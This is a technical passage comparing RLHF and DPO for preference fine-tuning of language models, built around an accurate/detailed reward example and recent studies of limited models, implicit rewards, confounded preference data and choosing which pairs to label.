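Online DPO does not always help a limited policy. Shi and colleagues constructed a case with two equally good answers and one bad one, in which the policy can make one good answer more likely than the bad one only by making the other good answer less likely. Because the preferences are symmetrical, offline DPO stays at equal probabilities whatever the size of the rewards. RLHF with a small β concentrates on one of the good answers and almost eliminates the bad one. In their numerical experiment with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO ended at the same poor solution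 as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme meant to bring its objective close to that of RLHF. The accurate/detailed example has no such symmetry to keep the policy at equal probabilities.

When only the reward model is limited, DPO reaches the best policy but RLHF may not. When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can do better than both. Shi and colleagues' example uses the same three answers with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, so the good answers are no longer equally good.

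If both models are limited but one can represent everything the other can and more, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. In one constructed case, the reward model can express only a single fixed score, which wrongly ranks one of two equally good answers above the other. RLHF still gets 0.729, against 0.667 for DPO, because favouring either good answer takes probability away from the bad one. In another, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF overshoot and lose to DPO by only about 0.000005. These examples show that either outcome is possible, but not how often each occurs or how large the difference would be in a real model.

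### Tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested the cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

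RLHF did better than online DPO with the exact reward and the limited policy, but worse with the limited reward model and a fully trainable policy. It also did worse when both the reward model and the policy were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the reward model.

These results agree with the theory, but they provide little evidence about offline DPO. The tests used online DPO, which received labels from the true reward throughout training, while RLHF with the limited reward model had only a learned approximation of that reward. Online DPO therefore had better information as well as a different loss. For stability, the RLHF runs did not use PPO but trained the policy on pairs of new answers, so that the gap between their implicit rewards matched the gap between their reward-model scores. The true reward measured only harmlessness, so the tests concern limited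 models in general, not interactions between criteria.

In a further test, neither model was limited, and the team multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. RLHF had a clear advantage over online DPO at the largest scale. The theory gives both methods the same optimum here, so the difference must come from how they approach it. Online DPO learns from choice probabilities, which barely change once the gap between two scores is large. Increasing the gap from 4 to 5, for example, only raises the chance of preferring the better answer from 98.2% to 99.3%. An interaction that only makes an already strong preference stronger would be hard to learn for the same reason.

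### Why writing is a harder target than scoring

In a language model, the probability of each word can depend on every earlier word, so its choices need not be independent. Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size, because a policy has to choose each word based on how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out, while a reward model only has to score the finished answer.

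Suppose the opening of an answer settles whether it will be detailed, and a later part settles whether it is accurate. In the reference model, accuracy doesn't depend on detail. The best policy should choose the opening according to the quantity

```
β log( average of exp( r/β ) over the reference model's continuations )
```

If the reference model is accurate half the time and β = 1, this quantity is 0.89 higher for a detailed opening than for a plain one. If the reference model is accurate 10% of the time, the difference drops to 0.36. If it is accurate only 1% of the time, the quantity is 0.63 lower for the detailed opening, which the policy should usually avoid. The reward is the same in all three cases, and a reward model could learn the same four scores.

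To use this interaction well, then, the policy must represent how likely it is to be accurate on each prompt before it writes the answer. This applies to both RLHF and DPO, because they aim for the same policy. But RLHF can learn the reward separately and then search for the best achievable policy, while DPO has to express the reward through the policy from the start.

### How the mix of pairs changes the result

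When the policy cannot represent the true reward, DPO has to settle for an approximation, and the mix of pairs in the dataset determines which one. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe this geometrically. Imagine a space in which each point is a complete list of scores, one for every answer to every prompt. The implicit rewards that a policy can express form a surface in this space, with far fewer dimensions than the space itself. If the true reward lies on the surface (ignoring constants for each prompt), DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

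```
sum over pairs of  n(y, y′) × KL( true choice probabilities ‖ implicit choice probabilities )
```

where n(y, y′) is the number of times the pair appears. Changing these numbers changes the result, even if there are unlimited labels and all of them follow the true preferences.

For the policy that chooses accuracy and detail independently, the surface consists of the additive rewards. The skewed dataset described earlier compares detail only between answers that match in accuracy, and mostly between accurate ones. DPO trained on this dataset produces a policy that includes detail 64% of the time. If four in five of those comparisons are between inaccurate answers instead, the policy includes detail 36% of the time. People's preferences are the same in both datasets, so DPO would produce the same policy from either if the policy could represent the interaction.

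Gopalan and colleagues show that the wrong mix can make a policy worse than it was before training. Their example has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making answer 1 more likely makes answer 2 less likely. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

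| Comparisons of 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 1 with 3 | P(answer 1) | P(answer 2) | P(answer 3) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the unbalanced dataset, most comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, and people usually prefer answer 1. DPO fits those choices by making answer 1 more likely, which takes probability away from answer 2, the best of the three. Missing answers don't explain this drop, because the reference model gives every answer a good chance and the dataset contains every pair.

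Balancing the pairs does not always fix the problem. If training starts from θ = 2, where the policy already produces answer 1 about 87% of the time, DPO with balanced pairs lowers the average reward by about 0.03. It makes answer 1 less likely, but most of the lost probability goes to answer 3, not answer 2.

RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way. Its policy's average reward, minus the KL penalty, must be at least as high as the reference model's, and the penalty is never negative. This guarantee depends on the reward model's accuracy, but developers fit reward models to the same kind of comparisons with the same loss, so a reward model that cannot represent the true reward is just as sensitive to the mix of pairs.

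### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in a training pair. These numbers can account for the parts of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so those parts no longer distort it.

Without a constraint, the extra numbers could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore multiplies each extra number by the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for that answer, and adds a penalty when the average of these products is not zero. If the average is zero, adding the extra numbers to the reward would not change the policy that RLHF would choose, to a first approximation. The approximation is good when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model.

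In the three-answer example, AuxDPO reaches an average reward of about 1.20 with either mix of pairs. Exact RLHF would reach about 1.42 with β = 1, the value that reproduces the DPO results in the table. AuxDPO falls short because at this β the policy moves too far from the reference model for the approximation to be accurate.

The accurate/detailed example shows a more serious limit. One can rewrite its reward as

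```
r = 3a + 2(a − ½)(d − ½) − ½
```

With a uniform reference model, the product term is uncorrelated with accuracy or detail alone, so AuxDPO's extra numbers absorb it completely. The policy that chooses the two qualities independently then learns only the 3a term. It becomes accurate 95% of the time but still includes detail only half the time. Its regularised value is 1.855, compared with 1.854 for offline DPO and 1.958 for RLHF. AuxDPO removes the dependence on the mix of pairs, but here it does so by leaving the interaction out of the policy.

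AuxDPO did better than DPO on language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% on held-out questions and AuxDPO scored 52.0%.

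In separate tests on smaller models, AuxDPO also had a significant advantage when the team trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. This fits the idea that AuxDPO compensates for a limited policy. But the extra numbers might also help by absorbing noise in individual labels, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. The team compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, but not with RLHF, and did not test whether any of the models had learned an interaction.

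## Why does a separate reward model often learn more from the same comparisons?

An explicit reward model tends to predict people's choices on new pairs better than a DPO policy does, even when both are trained from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same form of loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit reward models picked the preferred answer 75% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the DPO policies' implicit rewards.

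The equivalence theorems described earlier allow for this difference in learning, because they compare exact optima and assume that both models can express the same scores. A large network can fit its training comparisons in many ways, and the two kinds of training may end at different solutions. Researchers have proposed that the policy's target is more complicated than the reward, that rewards are simple enough to learn from fewer examples, and that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. None of the experiments behind these explanations varied an interaction between criteria, so applying the explanations to interactions is an inference.

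### A target that depends on the reference model

As explained earlier, a policy has to choose each token (a word or part of a word) with the rest of the answer in mind. Shi and colleagues write the best policy as

```
π*(yₜ)  is proportional to  π_ref(yₜ) × exp( q*(yₜ) / β )

q*(yₜ) = r(x, y)                                         if yₜ ends the answer
q*(yₜ) = β log( average of exp( q*(s) / β ) )            otherwise
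```

where the average is over the tokens s that the reference model might write next. Everything here also depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. To find q*, one starts at the end of the answer, where it equals the reward, and works backwards. Each step averages over the reference model's continuations and gives extra weight to those that score well.

Take the accurate/detailed reward, r = 2a − d + 2ad, with β = 1, and suppose that the policy settles accuracy first and detail second. The second choice is easy, because q* is then the reward itself. Detail is worth +1 after an accurate start and −1 after an inaccurate one. If the reference model adds detail half the time, the values for the first choice are

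```
q*(accurate)   = log( 0.5 e² + 0.5 e³ )   =   2.62
q*(inaccurate) = log( 0.5 e⁰ + 0.5 e⁻¹ )  =  −0.38
```

and the gap between them is 3.00. If the reference model adds detail 90% of the time, the gap rises to about 3.78. The last column of the table assumes that the reference model is accurate half the time.

| How often the reference model adds detail | q*(accurate) | q*(inaccurate) | Gap | How often the best policy is accurate |
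|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.16 | −0.07 | 2.22 | 90% |
| 50% | 2.62 | −0.38 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 90% | 2.93 | −0.84 | 3.78 | 98% |

The reward is the same in every row, but the DPO policy has to learn a different first step each time.

The interaction causes the variation in this table. Under the additive reward r = 2a − d, the later choice of detail is worth the same after either start, so it cancels and the gap is 2.00 in all three rows. The reference model can also change the gap. If it adds detail to 90% of accurate answers and 10% of inaccurate ones, the gap under the additive reward is 1.22, because an accurate start now usually leads to detail that readers dislike. The policy's target can therefore be complicated even when preferences are simple.

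DPO fits the policy to the comparisons without having to do this calculation. If the fit is perfect, the policy's token probabilities encode the right values. Limited data makes this difficult, because the policy then has to estimate a quantity that mixes people's preferences with the reference model's behaviour.

### How much more data the harder target can need

Shi and colleagues proved that this difficulty can make learning much worse. In their example, a model writes two tokens, and d numerical features describe each token. One part of the reward is a weighted sum of the first token's features, in which only k of the d weights are nonzero and k is much smaller than d. The other part is a single feature of the finished pair.

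In the proof, that pair feature equals a feature of the second token plus another weighted sum over the features of the first, with many nonzero weights. When the policy chooses the second token, the first is already fixed, so this extra sum adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice. It does affect the choice of the first token, which must therefore reflect both weighted sums, and this requires estimating up to d weights. The reward model receives the pair feature as an input, and the proof fixes its weight at the correct value, so the model has to estimate only the k nonzero weights of the earlier sum.

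Shi and colleagues fit the reward model with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They measure error as the average squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps on the training pairs. With n comparisons, the results are

```
explicit reward model:  error at most of order   √( k log d / n )
DPO policy:             error at least of order  d / n
```

The bound for DPO describes the worst case over possible rewards, but it applies to any method of fitting the policy. If d = 1,000 and k = 5, and we ignore the unknown constants, the bounds with 2,000 comparisons are 0.13 for the reward model and 0.50 for DPO. With 10,000 comparisons, they are 0.06 and 0.10. With 100,000, they are 0.019 and 0.010, so DPO has the smaller bound, because d/n shrinks faster than the square root.

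The proof guarantees the reward model an advantage only up to a certain amount of data, about 29,000 comparisons in this illustration. Beyond that the bounds reverse, but this doesn't mean that DPO overtakes the reward model, because the reward model's figure is an upper limit and fitting it without the penalty also gives an error of order d/n. For the trained policies, the RLHF bound shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so the guarantee covers an even smaller range.

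Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on an unusual form of reward model and on a fitting method suited to one particular reward. The example also provides no direct evidence about interacting criteria. Writing out the pair feature shows that the reward is the sum of one term for the first token and one for the second, so the tokens don't interact.

The accompanying experiment again used GPT-2 Large and PKU-SafeRLHF. Shi and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. One set of labels marked the better answer and another marked the safer one. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward models did better than the DPO policies' implicit rewards on both sets of labels.

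This fits the theory, but the training settings might also have contributed. The team used the same settings for both kinds of model and did little tuning. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO did much better with a low learning rate, and they set it to a tenth of the rate they used for their explicit reward models.

### Are rewards simpler than policies?

Swamy and colleagues separated two features of the implicit reward that might reduce its accuracy. They used about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of forum posts and trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. From the same fine-tuned model and the same comparisons, they built three kinds of reward:

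- a whole-answer reward, in which the model reads the entire summary and outputs one number
- a token-wise reward, which adds up the log-probabilities of the summary's tokens
- a DPO reward, which does the same but measures each log-probability against the reference model

The whole-answer reward predicted held-out comparisons most accurately, followed by the token-wise reward and then the DPO reward. Computing the score from token probabilities therefore reduced accuracy even without a reference model, and adding the reference model reduced it further.

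The team also tested the rewards on new summaries using best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N summaries of a post and GPT-4o judges the one the reward scores highest. As N grew, the three rewards ranked in the same order as before, whether the summaries came from the fine-tuned model or from a DPO-trained one. Even the DPO reward improved the DPO policy's output, but the whole-answer reward improved it more. GPT-4o's instructions listed accuracy, coverage and coherence, but it gave only a single verdict, so the results don't show how any of the rewards combined these criteria.

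Swamy and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "generation–verification gap", meaning that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, a model can learn what counts as success from a few comparisons in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is preferred to one that doesn't. Learning directly how to get through the maze requires comparisons that show the best direction at every square.

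They hypothesise that in tasks like this, the true reward is a simpler function than the best policy, and that neural networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples. If so, RLHF benefits because it first finds a simple reward and then considers only the policies that are best for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. They proved that direct training would give the same result if it searched the same restricted set, provided that the policy can represent the optimum for the learned reward and that the policy's own implicit reward is also simple. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction without learning a reward first.

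Rewards and policies are mathematically equivalent, but they are not equally hard to learn. Taking logarithms turns a policy into its implicit reward, but turning a reward into its best policy requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. A language model's scores for possible next tokens correspond to q*, so when DPO adjusts them it is already learning the policy.

Swamy and colleagues tested the hypothesis in several ways. In one test, they used reward models that score whole answers for best-of-N selection of summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't take a large network.

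They also looked for tasks in which the gap should disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons because the human dataset had none for this task. The team trained a policy with offline DPO, then gave it a round of online DPO in which an explicit reward model ranked the policy's new summaries. The online round raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most, whereas it had clearly helped with full-length summaries.

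In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A model that can compute this score must in effect have learned the human summary, so it could also write that summary out. Online DPO again brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached its highest possible score.

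When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the full-length comparisons, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO. If the hypothesis is right, this lead should vanish with unlimited data. They take the steady lead to mean that even the whole dataset is far too small to determine the best policy.

### Reliance on exact wording

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by how training on one pair changes the scores of other answers. For their analysis, they freeze the part of the network that turns text into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and train only the final layer. One training step on a pair then changes the explicit reward of a new answer y by an amount proportional to

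```
h(y) · ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) )
```

where h is the representation of the prompt and the whole answer, and the dot product measures similarity. The score rises if the new answer resembles the preferred answer more than the rejected one. Such representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer should gain too.

The implicit reward changes in a more complicated way. Each token of the new answer contributes a term for each token of the two training answers. The term measures how similar the text before the two tokens is, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. The coefficient is always positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it can be negative, most likely when either token could have appeared in the other's place, as with synonyms.

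For example, suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 30% of the time, "Certainly" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 20%. It then takes one small training step on a pair in which "Yes" was preferred to "No".

| Answer | Probability before | Relative change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | +0.9 |
| Certainly | 30% | −0.1 |
| No | 20% | −1.1 |
| Nope | 20% | −0.1 |

"Certainly" and "Nope" lose the same amount, since training affects them only because the probabilities must still add up to one. The model has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" but has learned nothing about the other two. Razin and colleagues proved that this holds generally for one-token answers when the representations are frozen. However long training lasts, the implicit reward ranks only 50% of pairs of answers that never appeared in training correctly, no better than guessing. An explicit reward model can rank such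 pairs correctly if the answers' representations are arranged suitably.

With longer answers, the implicit reward can do much worse than guessing. In a controlled test, the team used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and always marked agreement as preferred. They then trained four small language models, this time without freezing anything. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

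The tests on the six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters used ordinary preference data. In one set, the team trained the models on chat data from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. In another, they trained the models on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
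|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results after training on mathematics support the explanation well. Both rewards did almost perfectly on the original dataset, but only the explicit one still worked on solutions written differently. The two datasets may differ in more than wording, though.

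The results after training on chat are less clear. Rewording the answers narrowed the gap from 10.6 to 6.3 percentage points, because the explicit rewards lost more accuracy than the implicit ones. One would expect the gap to widen if sensitivity to wording were the main problem. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test answers already differ in wording from the training answers, which would explain why there was a gap before the rewording. This explanation is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

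The team tested two other possible causes of the gap by training explicit rewards on the representations of all the tokens in an answer, not just the last, and by training implicit rewards without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap. They also tested a reward model that is prompted with an answer and a question about whether it is good, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This score also comes from token probabilities, but they are the probabilities of a verdict rather than of the answer itself. The model's robustness to wording was similar to that of the explicit reward models.

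Explicit rewards also separated answers more widely, which is an advantage for reinforcement learning. After training on chat, the average gap between the scores of two answers from the same dataset was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier work by members of the same team had shown that reinforcement learning is slow when rewards barely distinguish between answers.

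### Does judging an answer require being able to write it?

The generation–verification gap may explain why implicit rewards are weak. A DPO model both judges and writes responses, so perhaps it judges badly because it also has to learn to write. Razin and colleagues tested this idea on a problem where writing is much harder than judging, which was finding Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known.

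One experiment trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes in which one was a valid cycle and the other was not. On new networks, the explicit reward ranked the valid route higher 98.0% of the time, and the implicit reward did so 99.3% of the time. Yet the DPO-trained model generated no valid cycles, even for the networks in its training data. Its implicit reward could identify valid cycles although the model had not learned to generate them, so the need to learn generation cannot be a general reason why implicit rewards are inaccurate.

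A theorem explains how this is possible. An implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ, even if training multiplies the policy's chance of writing a correct answer by at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 3 and β = 1, that factor is about 20. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy would write one at most about 20 times in a billion.

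The result is about ranking answers, which requires only a positive margin. Matching the strength of people's preferences is harder because the margin must also be the right size. With β = 0.1 and the same margin of 3, the factor is about 10 trillion, and a policy that matched this margin exactly would almost always write a correct answer. This follows from the closed form behind DPO, in which a policy whose implicit reward equals the true reward is also the best policy. Razin and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show that a DPO model can learn the right margins without learning to write correct answers.

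The counterexample also does not refute part of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. Their claim is about how many comparisons a model needs, and the Hamiltonian-cycle test did not vary that number. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but they reject it as an explanation for why explicit rewards rank answers more accurately.

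Several of the results fit both accounts. A token-wise reward should do worse than a whole-answer reward if policies are harder to learn than rewards, but also if token probabilities depend too much on wording. Sensitivity to wording would also explain why the gap disappears in the ROUGE-L test, because ROUGE-L counts matching words and a reward that tracks exact wording would be at no disadvantage.

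The result for two-word summaries is harder to explain by sensitivity to wording alone, because the theorem about one-token answers implies that implicit rewards generalise poorly to new words even in short answers. But summaries this short may leave little room for improvement, and the test compared the trained policies, not the accuracy of the rewards. The success of small reward models is evidence that the reward is simple, and sensitivity to wording doesn't explain that success.

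Neither account explains why implicit rewards trained on chat scored about 10 points higher than explicit ones on mathematics and code. If an explicit reward model had learned a simpler and more general rule, it should transfer better. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result. So far, sensitivity to wording is a demonstrated weakness of implicit rewards, while the simplicity of rewards plausibly explains some of the difference between the resulting policies.

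### What this could mean for interacting criteria

Explicit rewards have a measured advantage in predicting overall preferences, but it might not carry over to interactions between criteria. In the frozen setting that Razin and colleagues analysed, it can even reverse. Suppose the representation of a finished answer records only accuracy and detail, as two separate numbers. An explicit reward that trains only the final layer is then a weighted sum of the two. With the accurate/detailed reward and all pairings equally common, it finds the additive fit from earlier, which gives detail no weight.

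A policy with the same frozen representation can do better. If it settles accuracy first, the text so far shows whether the answer is accurate when the policy chooses whether to add detail. Its final layer can then capture the whole interaction by making detail more likely after an accurate start and less likely after an inaccurate one. The explicit reward could learn the interaction too if the representation also recorded the combination of the two qualities. Developers usually train the whole network, which lets the representation change in this way, so the example shows only that the frozen analysis doesn't favour explicit rewards for interactions.

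The wording problem could still affect what a policy learns about an interaction. Suppose a few stock phrases introduce the extra detail in the training answers. DPO might teach the model to use those phrases after accurate statements and avoid them after inaccurate ones, without teaching it much about detail expressed in other words. The paraphrase tests make this a reasonable concern, but they measured whole preferences, so lower accuracy on paraphrases doesn't show that a model has lost the interaction in particular.

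A direct test would train both kinds of reward on answers in which accuracy and detail vary independently. Researchers could then measure how much each reward changes when they add detail to accurate answers and to inaccurate ones, first in the original wording and then in paraphrases. Comparing the two changes would show whether a reward has failed to learn the interaction or the reward is less accurate overall. Repeating the test with reference models that add detail at different rates would show whether the calculated change in the policy's target makes the interaction harder to learn in practice.

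## What does a fixed set of comparisons leave out, and does sampling new answers supply it?

A model can learn how criteria interact only if the compared answers combine them in enough different ways, and a fixed dataset may leave some combinations out. A policy that writes new answers during training can produce the missing combinations. But the new answers add information about people's preferences only if they are labelled by people or by a judge that accurately predicts those preferences.

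### How varied the answers need to be

With ten yes/no criteria, an additive score has 10 effects. Letting pairs of criteria interact adds 45 more. The criteria can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination could have its own score. Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. To determine all of these differences, a dataset needs answers covering at least 11 combinations if the score is additive, 56 if pairs of criteria can interact, and all 1,024 if any combination might matter.

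The accurate/detailed reward, r = 2a − d + 2ad, shows what can happen when one kind is missing. Suppose labellers make only two sorts of comparison: answers with both qualities against answers with neither, and accurate but plain answers against answers with neither. With enough labels, a model learns that the first gap is 3 points and the second is 2. If v is the score of an answer that is only detailed, the interaction is

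```
3 − 2 − v + 0  =  1 − v
```

and every value of v fits the labels equally well. An additive model takes the interaction to be zero, so it puts v at +1, because detail adds one point to an accurate answer. The true value is −1. With β = 1 and a reference model that writes the four kinds equally often, the best policy for the additive guess includes detail in 73% of its inaccurate answers, when it should do so in 27%.

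An explicit reward model trained on these pairs has the same gap. Its loss doesn't depend on the score of a detailed but inaccurate answer, so that score comes from pre-training, other prompts or the network's general tendencies. The score may be better or worse than the additive guess. A DPO policy has this problem too, and more labels on the same two sorts of pair would help neither.

But the missing comparison is easy to interpret once someone makes it. If 100 people each compared a detailed inaccurate answer with a plain inaccurate one, about 27 would choose the detailed answer, whereas the additive guess is 73.

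### When qualities change together

A large dataset can still confound the qualities of its answers. If labellers only compared "both" with "neither", we could infer from their choices that accuracy, detail and the combination are worth 3 points in total, but not how much each contributes.

One cheap way of building preference data makes this problem likely. A larger and a smaller model from the same family each answer every prompt, and developers mark the larger model's answer as preferred without asking a judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that any habit on which the two models differ then predicts the label. If p is the share of a model's answers that have some feature, such as bullet points, someone who looks only at that feature can pick the preferred answer with accuracy

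```
½ + ½ × | p_larger − p_smaller |
```

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 80% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't reduce this figure, because the same two models answer all of them.

The average can also hide the problem. For example, the larger model might use headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. Headings would then not predict the label across an equal mix of the two subjects, but would predict it 80% of the time within each subject. A policy that learned this pattern would have learned an interaction between headings and subject that is unrelated to what people want.

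Curci and colleagues found large differences of this kind in real data. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs written by Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and a language-model judge. The length difference disappeared for pairs of OLMo 2 models, but other stylistic differences remained. On school maths problems, the team trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, excluding length. It distinguished preferred from rejected answers with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00, meaning perfect separation, for another.

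DPO on the judged dataset raised a small OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while DPO on datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. During training, the policies ranked the single-pair data correctly much more often than the judged data, as one would expect if they had found an easy shortcut.

The two kinds of dataset differ in the number of models and in the use of a judge, so the team also tried nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. The average gain was larger than with single pairs for three of the trained models, rising from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for the third. A fourth did not improve, and the results stayed well below those with judged data. The team didn't remove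 the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. They tested only DPO, but a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same shortcut.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Human labels cost much more than model-written answers, so developers can generate many answers to each prompt and pay for labels only on the most useful pairs.

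This could help a lot with interactions that involve a rare quality. In the earlier case where 95% of answers are accurate and half are detailed, 100 comparisons between a detailed inaccurate answer and a plain inaccurate one would measure the effect of detail in inaccurate answers about as precisely as 15,000 random pairs. If the model writes two answers to each prompt, only one prompt in 800 gets both kinds of inaccurate answer. If it writes eight, one in 33 does, and labellers still need to judge only one pair per prompt.

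In practice, developers don't know in advance which answers are accurate, so they need a way to choose pairs from what the model itself can measure. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derived one for DPO. For each candidate pair, they compute a vector g that records how much the gap between the two implicit rewards would change if each of the policy's parameters changed. Averaging the products g gᵀ over the chosen pairs gives an information matrix, Σ. They proved that with n labels, the trained policy falls short of the best policy by an amount that is, up to constants, at most

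```
trace( I Σ⁻¹ ) / n
```

where I measures how strongly each parameter affects the answers the policy writes. They also proved a lower bound of the same form, which applies on average to any way of fitting the policy to those labels. The best mix of pairs is therefore the one that makes the trace smallest. Finding it exactly requires knowing the best policy, so Han and colleagues use the reference model in its place, and they show that this works nearly as well when the two are close.

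In the accurate/detailed example, suppose the policy has one parameter each for accuracy, detail and their product. Comparing "both" with "neither" gives g = (1, 1, 1), and comparing "accurate only" with "neither" gives g = (1, 0, 0). Raising the detail parameter by 1 and lowering the product parameter by 1 changes neither gap, so Σ has no inverse, and no number of labels on these two comparisons can separate the detail effect from the product effect. Adding a comparison of "detailed only" with "neither", which gives g = (0, 1, 0), makes Σ invertible, so the effects can be separated. Comparing near-duplicate answers causes the same difficulty, because the resulting g vectors are close to zero.

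But the method can only look for effects that the policy can represent, and the proof assumes that the policy can represent the true reward. If the policy had no parameter for the product, the first two comparisons would seem sufficient, and the criterion would give no reason to collect the third.

Han and colleagues tested the method on simulated preferences, with 16 candidate answers for each of 200 prompts. The shortfall was smaller than with two earlier methods, by 4% to 44% for Dope and by 58% to 61% for a version of ActiveDPO that chose all its pairs in one batch. Choosing the answers the reference model was most likely to write did badly. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on half or 60% of about 160,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 preferred the Pythia model's answers more often when the method had chosen the comparisons than when they had been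 chosen arbitrarily. None of these tests measured an interaction between criteria.

When developers collect a separate label for each criterion, they can also choose which criterion to ask about. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let the current policy write new answers in each of six rounds and collected 300 new labels per round, using reward models in place of human labellers. Their method favours questions whose likely label seems to conflict with the policy and whose resulting update would differ from those already made for that criterion. It reached the highest average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, which had two to five criteria each, but its lead on the five-criterion dataset was at most 0.23 points on scores of about 70.

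Vu and colleagues also tried leaving out every pair on which the criteria disagreed about the better answer, and average reward fell in all nine settings. Such pairs show where a policy has to trade one criterion against another, which is different from showing how the criteria interact. In the accurate/detailed example, the only such pair compares "accurate only" with "detailed only", and the other five pairs would still reveal the interaction. The method also collects labels for one criterion at a time, so the labels don't show how people combine the criteria.

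### Frozen scores and fresh labels

In the usual form of online RLHF, developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it. The policy may then write thousands of answers unlike any in the dataset, but sampling them adds nothing to what the reward model learned about people's judgements from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues make this point with the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data can't add information about its source. They add that, in principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling any answers.

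So if the reward model has extrapolated additively in the accurate/detailed example, further sampling only brings the policy closer to the optimum for the wrong reward.

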